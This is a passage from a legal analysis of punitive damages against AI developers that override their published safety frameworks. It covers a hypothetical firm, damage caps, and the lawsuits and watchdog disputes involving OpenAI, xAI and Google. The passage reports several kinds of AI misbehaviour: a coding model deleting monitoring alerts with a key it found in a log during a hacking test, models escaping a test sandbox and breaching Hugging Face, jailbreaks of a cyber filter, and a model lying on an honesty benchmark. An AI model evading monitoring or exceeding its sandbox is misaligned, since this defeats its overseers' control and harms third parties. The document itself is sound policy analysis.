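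The memo's effect on the other factors depends on what else Larkfield did. One override is an isolated incident, but five signed overrides of the same threshold would show repetition. If Larkfield published the memo on the day of the release, it deceived nobody about the filter. But if its website still promised 200 hours of successful testing, the memo would show that the chief executive knew the promise was false.

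Jurors may also hear that an override endangered other people, although they can't punish the company for injuring those people. Jesse Williams smoked about three packs of Marlboros a day and died of lung cancer. His widow's lawyer asked an Oregon jury to think about "how many other Jesse Williams" there had been in the state. The jury awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages against Philip Morris, a ratio of almost 97 to 1.

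The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that due process forbids punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Philip Morris had no chance to show, for example, that another smoker had known the risks. Jurors may still consider harm to others when they decide how reprehensible the conduct was. The Oregon Supreme Court had found it hard to see why a jury should consider conduct that it couldn't punish. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, compared punitive damages to criminal sentences and would have let juries punish a company for harming people outside the case.

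Although the distinction is hard for a jury to apply, it limits what lawyers can ask for. The patient's lawyer may say that Larkfield's release put every hospital in the country at risk, but may not ask for $1 million for each hospital.

### Ratios and caps

The U.S. Supreme Court has refused to set a maximum ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. It said in *State Farm* that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, that four times may be close to the constitutional limit, and that an equal amount may be the most a court can allow when the compensation is substantial. It thought the Campbells' $1 million in compensation was substantial and that their punitive award should probably be about the same.

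Suppose a jury awards a patient $10 million in compensation, made up of $4 million for medical bills and lost earnings and $6 million for pain and disability. The table gives the punitive award at three ratios, then the most she could keep under the caps in Florida and Texas.

| Ratio | Punitive award without a cap | Florida's ordinary cap | Florida's higher cap | Texas's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
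| 1 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $8.75 million |
| 4 | $40 million | $30 million | $40 million | $8.75 million |
| 9 | $90 million | $30 million | $40 million | $8.75 million |

California has no general cap, so only the constitutional limits would apply there. Larkfield would argue for a ratio of 1. In a brief supporting Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, cites five federal appeals courts that adopted this ratio where compensation was substantial and the conduct was not heinous. The patient would cite *Romo*, in which the final award was just under five times the compensation. An award between $10 million and $50 million therefore seems much more likely to survive an appeal than one of $90 million. If the maximum fine for breaking a published safety framework were $1 million, Larkfield could also use the third guidepost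 to argue for the lower end of that range.

Texas caps punitive damages at twice the economic damages plus up to $750,000 of the other compensatory damages, or at $200,000 if that is more. The patient's limit is therefore $8.75 million (2 × $4 million + $0.75 million). The limit is lower for people with small economic losses. If her $10 million consisted of $1 million for bills and lost earnings and $9 million for pain, the limit would fall to $2.75 million.

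Under Florida's cap on punitive damages, a written justification could directly change the amount. The statute, as reproduced on the legal information site FindLaw, normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. The limit rises to four times the compensation or $2 million if the defendant acted "solely" for unreasonable financial gain and its policymakers actually knew of the danger and the high likelihood of injury. There is no cap if the defendant specifically intended to harm the plaintiff.

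A memo in which Larkfield's chief executive considered only the $60 million cost of waiting would help the patient prove the financial motive. Proof of that motive, together with proof that she knew injuries were highly likely, could be worth another $10 million. But her original memo also said the old filter stopped most attempts, which might be enough to show that money was not her only reason.

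A Florida case against Tesla shows how much the limit on punitive damages can depend on which compensation figure a court multiplies. In April 2019, George McGee bent down to look for his phone while driving a Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury set compensation at about $129 million and assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee, which left Tesla owing $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

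The award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, which is well over Florida's ordinary cap of three times ($127.71 million), but about 1.6 times the full compensation, which is well under the cap calculated on that basis (about $387 million). According to Michigan Public (2025), the parties also disagree about which figure they meant in a pre-trial agreement that limited punitive damages to three times compensation.

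The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal reported, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap to Tesla's share.

The same question could arise whenever somebody misuses an AI model. If a jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the extortion gang, and the court multiplied only Larkfield's share, a ratio of 4 would produce a punitive award of about $13 million instead of $40 million.

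### Disasters and near misses

Punitive damages do least to deter the disasters that safety frameworks mainly address. Suppose an attack kills 1,000 people and each family is entitled to $10 million in compensatory damages, or $10 billion in total. If the developer and its insurers can pay only $2 billion, the families will receive a fifth of what they are owed. A punitive award of nine times the compensatory damages would add $90 billion to the judgment without increasing the amount the developer and its insurers can pay.

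This also affects whether the company buys safeguards beforehand. If the attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $10 million, but the company and its insurers can expect to pay only $2 million. A $5 million safeguard that removes the risk would therefore benefit society but cost the company and its insurers more than it saves them. OpenAI's framework covers harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, which is several times more than most companies could pay.

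Courts generally don't want punitive damages to destroy a defendant. The judge in the Tesla case told jurors they couldn't award an amount that would ruin the company financially, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). When one override injures many people, Florida generally allows only the first successful plaintiff to collect punitive damages for it. A later plaintiff has to persuade the judge that the earlier punishment was too small, and the court then deducts what the company has already paid.

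If the gang's attack had failed and hurt nobody, the patients would have had no injury to sue over. Texas law bars punitive damages when a plaintiff wins only nominal damages. This gap in liability would matter less if companies could always pay for the disasters they cause. A company that pays $10 billion once in 1,000 releases has, on average, the same reason to be careful as one that pays $10 million every time. But a company that can pay only $2 billion benefits from the 999 releases that cause no disaster without paying the full $10 billion for the one that does.

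In a concurring opinion in *Gore*, Justice Stephen Breyer described economists' proposal for a related problem, that some victims never sue. They suggested dividing the total harm by the number of lawsuits likely to succeed. If only one in four injured patients could trace the attack to Larkfield, each successful one would receive four times her own loss, a punitive ratio of 3. This doesn't help with a disaster that would bankrupt the company.

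The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to make AI developers pay for the disasters they risked, but *Philip Morris* would be an obstacle. Suppose the attack delays one patient's treatment by an hour and costs her $50,000, but could have killed her and 1,000 other people. At a ratio of 9, she would receive $450,000 in punitive damages. A court could allow more by counting the harm of her own potential death, since the U.S. Supreme Court accepts potential harm to the plaintiff as part of the comparison. *Philip Morris* would prevent the court from adding the 1,000 other deaths, although her lawyer could mention them to show how reprehensible the release was.

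## Overrides alleged against AI developers

Every accusation against a real AI developer is more complicated than the case against Larkfield. Critics have accused companies of ignoring their published thresholds, but nobody claims that this caused an injury. People who have sued over deaths and injuries mostly allege hurried testing and ignored warnings, and the thresholds don't cover the kind of harm they describe. Most of these disputes involve OpenAI, and almost everything in the lawsuits is still an allegation.

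### GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused the company of leaving out safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires at that level. Since January, California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the alleged lapse would have been illegal. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

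The dispute is about one row of a table in which OpenAI lists capability thresholds, their associated risks and the safeguards required. For a High cybersecurity model, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", and it lists no other condition. The risk column says the model could automate and multiply ordinary cyberattacks. It also describes a risk that arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A model that had this ability and could evade OpenAI's monitors might undermine the company's control of every other risk.

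OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published the day the model was released, says the company had "recently realized" that this wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence yet that GPT-5.3-Codex did. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

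The wording favors the critics, because OpenAI limited several safeguards in the last column to particular situations, such as external deployment, and could have mentioned autonomy there too. OpenAI's best argument from the text is the column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant for a particular risk. Only the second danger concerns misalignment, and that danger depends on autonomy. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also slightly supports OpenAI. It listed misalignment safeguards among the requirements for High cybersecurity models but added "probably", so at least one careful reader had doubts before the dispute began.

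Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes. Its spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it, but U.S. government testers saw it make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. In one of OpenAI's own hacking exercises, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, and used the key to delete the alerts before finishing the task. This shows some ability to defeat monitoring, but not that the model would do such a thing unprompted, because OpenAI had told it to attack the network.

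OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. If the framework required the safeguards, that statement is strong evidence that they were missing.

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI went ahead without a required safeguard, as Larkfield did. OpenAI explained what the framework was supposed to mean but left its text alone, so it did not rewrite the threshold. It also did not reclassify an inconvenient result, since it applied the High rating as a precaution without being certain that the rating was warranted. There was no override if OpenAI's interpretation of the framework is correct.

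A knowing breach would be hard to prove. The experts who reviewed the model apparently thought the requirement didn't apply, and people who honestly misread a rule aren't deliberately breaking it. The note in the system card supports OpenAI because the company wrote it before anyone complained. But it also shows that OpenAI had noticed the problem by the time of the release, and the Midas Project argues that the company should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. The evidence falls far short of conscious disregard, since nobody has linked the missing safeguards to an injury. In February the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release appears to have followed.

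The system card records another decision that a plaintiff might find more useful. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours trying to get past the filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests. They found a single message that worked on about 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 tries at each. Other testers spent 1,375 hours and found six methods that worked on every sample request. OpenAI decided their findings were "not blocking", because the model had other layers of protection, and promised to fix the weaknesses.

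Larkfield's testers took nine hours to defeat its filter, so the two cases are closely similar. But OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how long a filter must withstand attack, and the Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient as a whole, so the release broke no threshold on this point. If a criminal had used one of those methods against a hospital, though, the test results would be much better evidence of what OpenAI knew than the argument over autonomy would be.

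### xAI and Google

The clearest numerical breach that critics allege involves xAI. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's account. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

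As with GM's ignition switch, anyone can compare the number with the limit, but the number is little evidence of whether anyone would get hurt. A plaintiff would need evidence that xAI's executives connected a model's lying on a test with a physical danger, and nobody has alleged an injury.

Gallagher also accuses Google of skipping an evaluation. In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6 percent on a benchmark where the company's Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". A spokesperson first said that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had done further safety evaluations. If Google did those evaluations, its lapse was a failure to publish them. Otherwise, its position would resemble Ford's after Ford skipped the Bronco's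 roof tests, but without the engineers' warnings that made Ford's decision look deliberate.

### People v. OpenAI

OpenAI's argument about autonomy became harder to repeat in July 2026, when two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face after reportedly working for days without direction. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. But for the newer models, OpenAI would probably have to argue that it learned of their autonomy only from the attack, or that the tests were not "large-scale internal deployment".

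Johnston and other safety advocates also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, where the framework requires a halt. Johnston conceded that this was disputable. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most serious kind. OpenAI did not answer directly when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical. Even if they were, continuing to develop them before the attack would be an override only if OpenAI had already concluded that they were Critical, but its chief scientist has said that the company underestimated the model.

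On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. That would be an override, or close to one. The accusation appears in the opening paragraphs, which don't identify the policies or the people who broke them. Bonta blames a culture there that puts growth ahead of safety, and he did not sue any executive personally.

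Bonta's allegations about what OpenAI knew vary in strength. He writes that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it may have consciously disregarded a danger, but if it missed them, it was at most careless. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The delay is embarrassing because OpenAI had promised constant oversight, but it is also evidence that nobody in charge knew what was happening.

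The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections from experimental models, though it builds those protections into released ones. That choice can have a good reason, since a test of what a model can do is of little use if the model refuses to try. The danger then depends on the test environment, so a plaintiff would need to know who had been told that the environment was weak.

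According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The dates of these incidents matter more than the total, because those OpenAI discovered after July can't show what it expected when it ran the tests. Any it knew about before then would be like the Bronco II rollovers that Ford knew about while designing the Explorer.

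Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. He wants court orders to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, as well as restitution, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. He isn't asking for punitive damages. The state can win without proving malice, although a judge may consider how willful the conduct was when setting the civil penalties.

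If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). But it might count far more, for example by treating each misleading statement to a customer as a separate violation. The orders and the surrender of profits could cost OpenAI much more than that.

The harm reported so far is also modest. Hugging Face said the attackers gained access to five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing models and applications were unaffected. Hugging Face could in principle seek punitive damages itself, because section 3294 protects other people's rights as well as their safety, but it would have to prove that an officer, director or managing agent of OpenAI knew the models would probably break into someone's systems.

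Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. OpenAI also says that immediately after the attack it paused some research involving models that could run code, and that stricter security has brought "great cost and delays". These steps would help OpenAI answer a claim that it remained indifferent after July, but they are weaker evidence of what its executives believed before then. The court has not yet decided whether any of Bonta's allegations are true.

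### Raine and the GPT-4o lawsuits

The private plaintiffs do seek punitive damages. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was then using GPT-4o. California doesn't award punitive damages for wrongful death, so the Raines are seeking them on Adam's behalf, as damages he could have claimed if he had lived.

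In their amended complaint against OpenAI, from October 2025, the Raines allege conduct that resembles rewriting a safety threshold. They say OpenAI once instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, replaced this in May 2024 with an instruction to continue the conversation, and relaxed the rule again two months before Adam Raine died. If that is true, OpenAI made a deliberate choice about the danger that killed him. To show malice, the Raines would have to prove that the people who changed the rule expected the change to put users in danger. OpenAI could argue that it made the change for safety, because a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nowhere to turn.

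The Raines also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. The flags are strong evidence that OpenAI could have known about the danger to Adam, but a corporation's malice depends on what its senior people knew. If no one read the flags, they would support a negligence claim much better than a claim for punitive damages. The case for punitive damages would be stronger if an executive knew that the system raised thousands of such flags and that nobody acted on them. OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards, in breach of its terms of use.

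That month, seven more plaintiffs sued over GPT-4o in California, four of them over suicides. The others, including a Canadian named Allan Brooks, said that ChatGPT had fed delusions or caused other psychological harm. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for Brooks in Los Angeles, also names Altman as a defendant. In June 2026, the group's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) made similar accusations, alleging that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and squeezed months of testing into one week because of competition.

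The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model and moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before. Safety staff allegedly asked for more time to study how the system might harm users, and Altman refused. According to the complaint, an employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe, and the team that tests for catastrophic risks later admitted that its work had been "squeezed".

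If a jury believed this, the plaintiffs could easily show who made the decision. Altman is an officer, so they would not need to argue about managing agents as the plaintiffs did in *White* and *Morgan*. They would also have evidence of a commercial motive, as the plaintiffs did in *Buell-Wilson*.

But a request for more time doesn't show what the staff feared. If they told Altman that the model might encourage suicidal users, the case for conscious disregard would be strong. If they said only that they had not finished testing, he would have known that the risk was uncertain, not that harm was probable. The plaintiffs' lawyers will presumably look for the messages in which the staff made their request.

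Some of the warnings in the complaints also came too late to prove what Altman knew at the launch. Both the Lines and Florida complaints quote a statement by Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He posted it on May 17, 2024, four days after the launch, and it is a general criticism that doesn't mention any danger to users' mental health. OpenAI's later admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" is more specific, but it would be most useful to people injured after OpenAI knew about the problem and kept the model available.

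These lawsuits fit the definition of an override poorly. The Florida complaint notes that OpenAI's framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, but it also says the team responsible looks for catastrophic risks. Another month of testing whether GPT-4o could help build a weapon would probably have revealed nothing about how it talked to a lonely teenager. A plaintiff who relied on the framework would have the same problem as the patient in the example of the misplaced decimal point, because the missing precaution dealt with a different risk. The plaintiffs' better argument is that OpenAI cut short the wider testing its staff wanted, whatever the framework required.

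### Doe

In 2026 a woman identified as Jane Doe sued OpenAI for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who was stalking her and helped him plan violence, and that OpenAI had restored his account. When she reported him, the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing further, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Police later arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including assault with a deadly weapon.

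Doe doesn't need to prove that OpenAI understood a risk spread across millions of users, because she says she told the company about the man herself. In its written reply, OpenAI also acknowledged that her report was serious. For punitive damages, the main question may be who wrote the reply. A support worker who answers complaints is unlikely to be a managing agent, so Doe would have to show that someone senior read her report, or knew and accepted that the company routinely left such reports unanswered.

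Doe might also have to distinguish *College Hospital*, where the administrator had heard only a rumor and confronted the colleague it concerned. If Doe's account is right, OpenAI had a direct report from the victim and did less than that administrator. Her case shows that a plaintiff can try to prove conscious disregard without relying on a safety threshold, if the company received a sufficiently specific warning.

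### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said it was the first state to do so and accused them of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings" (Fortune, 2026). Florida alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, harmed children's thinking and collected their data without their parents' permission. OpenAI replied that it keeps training ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm dangerous conversations and direct people to real-world help (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). By November, at least eight states were suing the company over its chatbot.

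Florida makes two allegations about skipped reviews that look more like overrides than anything in its account of GPT-4o. It says that in December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of the coming GPT-4 model, although the panel had not approved all of them. In 2023 Altman allegedly told OpenAI's president that another model did not need a safety review, and attributed this to the company's general counsel. The general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

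A written denial from the person who supposedly granted an exemption would be damaging in a case about that model. But the Florida Attorney General relies on a magazine article for its account of this exchange and does not connect the missing review to a particular injury, as *State Farm* would require.

Unlike Bonta, Uthmeier asks for damages as well as penalties and court orders. In his claim for gross negligence, he alleges "a conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives and safety. Florida's definition of gross negligence includes indifference, which makes it looser than California's test for malice. Uthmeier also alleges that OpenAI and Altman "were aware, or should have been aware" of the danger, but conscious disregard requires actual awareness.

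The state's claim for civil penalties has an even lower standard. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, and a violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI could therefore have to pay these penalties without any finding about what its executives knew.

Uthmeier's request for punitive damages may be premature. Florida requires plaintiffs to show a judge some supporting evidence before they can claim punitive damages, which probably explains why he only "reserves the right" to seek them in the individual claims. Yet his final list of requests includes them. When a judge considers the evidence, the allegation that Altman rushed the launch to beat Google could also help the state prove a purely financial motive and qualify for Florida's higher cap.

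### Rulings by December 2026

| Dispute | What OpenAI allegedly disregarded | Punitive damages sought | Last major step reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Misalignment safeguards in its framework | No lawsuit | OpenAI denied a breach in February 2026 |
| *People v. OpenAI* | Internal policies and signs of weak safeguards | No | Filed in November 2026 |
| *Raine* | Its earlier rule on self-harm, and requests for more testing | Yes | OpenAI denied liability in November 2025 |
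| Other GPT-4o suits | Requests for more testing | Yes | Lines complaint dated June 2026 |
| *Doe* | A victim's report about a user | Yes | Filed in 2026 |
| *Florida v. OpenAI* | Staff warnings and safety reviews | Yes, though perhaps too early | Filed in June 2026 |

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the punitive damages claims in these cases may go to a jury. An early ruling would settle little, because the judge would decide only whether the allegations were sufficient, as in *Taylor*.

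No court appears to have found that the developer of a general-purpose AI model consciously disregarded a danger. The closest finding is the punitive damages award over Tesla's Autopilot system, which Tesla has appealed. The jury applied Florida law, under which indifference can be enough for punitive damages, so its verdict doesn't establish that Tesla's executives knew people would probably be hurt.

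## What punishing recorded overrides does to record-keeping

If a signed memo is the best evidence against Larkfield, its lawyers may advise the chief executive not to write one next time. They might also replace the 200-hour requirement with "appropriate testing", or run fewer tests so that fewer results require a decision. Larkfield would be harder to sue but no safer, and it could even become more dangerous, because its engineers would have less to learn from and nobody would have to give reasons for a release.

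For this worry to be justified, fear of lawsuits has to change what companies write down, and writing less has to protect them.

### The analysis missing at GM

Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits changed GM. In the 1970s and 1980s, he writes, the big American carmakers made detailed estimates of the costs and risks of safety features, and juries punished them for it. In a 1996 Alabama case, a man paralyzed in a crash blamed the door latches of his Chevrolet Blazer. His side presented evidence that GM had estimated fixing the latches would cost $916 million, and he won $150 million, including $100 million in punitive damages.

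Viscusi found no mention of any safety study, of the switch or anything else, in the 315-page Valukas report on GM's ignition switch. He argues that GM's neglect of safety was "likely a response" to the earlier verdicts, but concedes that the causal link "is not known".

There is little evidence that punishing companies for recorded overrides changes what they record. GM's list of words to avoid suggests that lawsuits affected how its engineers wrote, but GM still calculated costs. In 2005, an engineering manager estimated that a better switch would cost 90 cents per car, plus $400,000 for machinery. GM's chief executive testified that in 2007 the company put the cost of a recall at $100 million. GM apparently never estimated how many people would die. Fear of a jury could explain that, but Valukas found that the engineers had not recognized a safety problem, so they may have seen no reason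 to estimate deaths.

Whatever the reason, the missing estimate of deaths may have been expensive. Viscusi multiplies the 13 deaths that GM first acknowledged by $9.1 million, the government's value of a statistical life, and gets $118 million, more than the recall would have cost. With the 50 deaths that the administrator of GM's compensation program had accepted by January 2015, it is $455 million. He admits this relies on hindsight, since nobody had those totals in 2007, but a company that never estimates deaths can't find out in time that a recall is worth paying for.

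### Why AI developers may investigate less

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits add to the commercial reasons AI companies already have not to look for dangers in their own products. A developer can present its research into those dangers as proof that it was careful. But the same research may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages.

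He expects the problem to be worse in AI than elsewhere. Makers of cars, chemicals and household goods answer to regulators who can demand tests or order recalls, but AI developers have had no comparable regulator. The public also depends on AI developers to an unusual degree, because they hold much of the expertise needed to understand the most advanced models.

In one of his examples, a developer must decide how to release a model that criminals might misuse. If customers reach the model through its servers, the developer's logs can show who used it and for what. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of an attack often can't prove which model the attackers used. The riskier kind of release therefore makes the developer harder to sue. Larkfield's injured patient could show that the new filter would have stopped the gang, but only because Larkfield had logged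 the gang's requests.

Ramakrishnan used to be more optimistic about lawsuits. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States should regulate AI by building on tort law, because we didn't yet understand the risks well enough to write detailed rules. He now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that independent bodies must have the power to check what developers are doing.

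But he also describes how lawsuits bring information out. Plaintiffs who have to prove fault have a reason to investigate a company's precautions and internal debates, and the prospect of punitive damages gives them another. He cites a 2016 study that found private lawyers had helped start car recalls. The GM case fits this pattern, since a plaintiff's lawyer helped uncover the unrecorded change to the ignition switch. It's hard to say whether lawsuits bring out more information than the fear of them suppresses.

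### How a memo reaches the jury

After the patient sues, she can demand relevant documents from Larkfield and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. She can ask for emails, chat messages, test logs and drafts as well as formal memos. A judge may order her to keep trade secrets confidential, but her lawyers can usually still read them.

She must then persuade the judge to admit the documents as evidence. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. A party's own statements are an exception. In federal court, this exception includes what employees say about matters within their jobs. California's rule is narrower and depends on whether the employee had authority to speak for the company. If a Larkfield tester emailed the chief executive that the filter was useless, a California judge might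 not admit the email as proof that the filter was useless. The judge could still admit it as proof that the tester had warned the chief executive, because that is not a hearsay use, and the warning matters most in a dispute about conscious disregard.

Larkfield's lawyers might try to protect such documents with attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice but not the underlying facts. If a tester reports the nine-hour result to a lawyer, the message may be privileged, but the patient's lawyer can still ask the tester how long the filter lasted. Copying a lawyer on a business decision doesn't make it privileged.

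If Larkfield wants to prove its good faith by telling jurors that its lawyers approved the release, it will usually have to waive the privilege and disclose what they advised. A chief executive who gives her reasons only in a privileged memo may therefore have to choose between keeping the memo secret and using it in her defense.

Some judges have recognized another privilege, for "self-critical analysis", because they worried that disclosure would discourage candid internal reviews. It began with a 1970 decision protecting a hospital's staff meetings, but the privilege is weak. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to routine safety reviews made before an accident. The judges doubted that companies would stop reviewing safety just because a plaintiff might read the results. California's state courts cannot create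 privileges because the legislature has reserved that power, and a state appeals court rejected this one in 1996. Larkfield's memo would have almost no chance of protection.

### What a company loses by writing less

A company that runs fewer tests because it expects bad results may be willfully blind. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that defendants are willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. The court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. It was not deciding a punitive damages claim, but the reasoning in *Romo* was similar, because the jury could hold Ford's decision to skip its roof tests against the company.

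As in *Romo*, much depends on earlier warnings. The doctrine wouldn't help Larkfield's patient much if the company had never developed a hacking test and nobody there suspected a problem. A company can therefore still benefit from not looking, as long as it stops looking before anyone there suspects a problem.

If the chief executive avoids writing memos, her employees can still testify. Grimshaw's lawyers proved Ford's motive largely through Harley Copp's testimony, and Larkfield's outside testers would have their own records of how quickly they beat the filter. But witnesses forget, and a company can attack their motives, as Ford attacked Copp's. Ramakrishnan adds that plaintiffs may struggle to find an expert who can explain the evidence to a jury. Many qualified people used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and independent testing groups rely on those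 developers for access to models.

A company that writes nothing down also loses evidence in its favor. Kierans and colleagues argue that careful documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. They therefore want developers to document which risks they accept and why.

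That is good advice for an executive with honest reasons and good test results. An executive who expects patients to get hurt and plans to release the model anyway gains much less from a memo, and is more tempted to follow the advice to write nothing. The records most likely to be missing are therefore those a plaintiff seeking punitive damages would need.

**Vaguer thresholds.** No similar doctrine punishes a company for writing an unclear rule, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that ambiguity can help a developer accused of breaking one. But vague wording may protect a company less than its lawyers hope, because it doesn't hide what executives knew. Even if the framework required only "appropriate testing", the patient could still use the nine-hour result as evidence.

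### Removing the question of knowledge

Some of these incentives would disappear if punitive damages did not depend on what executives knew. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making punitive damages available even when a developer was merely negligent or not at fault. He disagrees with Ramakrishnan and others who think lawsuits should play a secondary role in governing AI.

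Weil imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a risky drug trial, in which 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

Under this rule, a company could no longer entirely avoid punitive damages by leaving out a memo. But the amount would depend on the chance and size of a disaster, and the company's own risk estimates would be obvious evidence of both. Lawyers might therefore worry less about records of what executives believed and more about records of how dangerous the model was. In the example, the punitive award is 200 times each participant's compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts resist such high multiples and that his proposal would change the existing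 requirement of malice or recklessness.

His proposal for compulsory insurance might do more for record-keeping. Before deploying a dangerous model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it or have enough capital to cover the risk itself. An insurer can refuse a company that has no test results, while a jury can only decide afterwards what to infer from their absence.

### Laws that require records

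Developers also have to keep some records whatever their lawyers advise, mainly under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The developer publishes them | The developer publishes them "in detail" | The developer defines risk tiers and submits its framework to the EU's AI Office |
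| Decision to proceed | Public summary of risk assessments at release | The same | Detailed written justification to the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
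| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Legal duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

#### California

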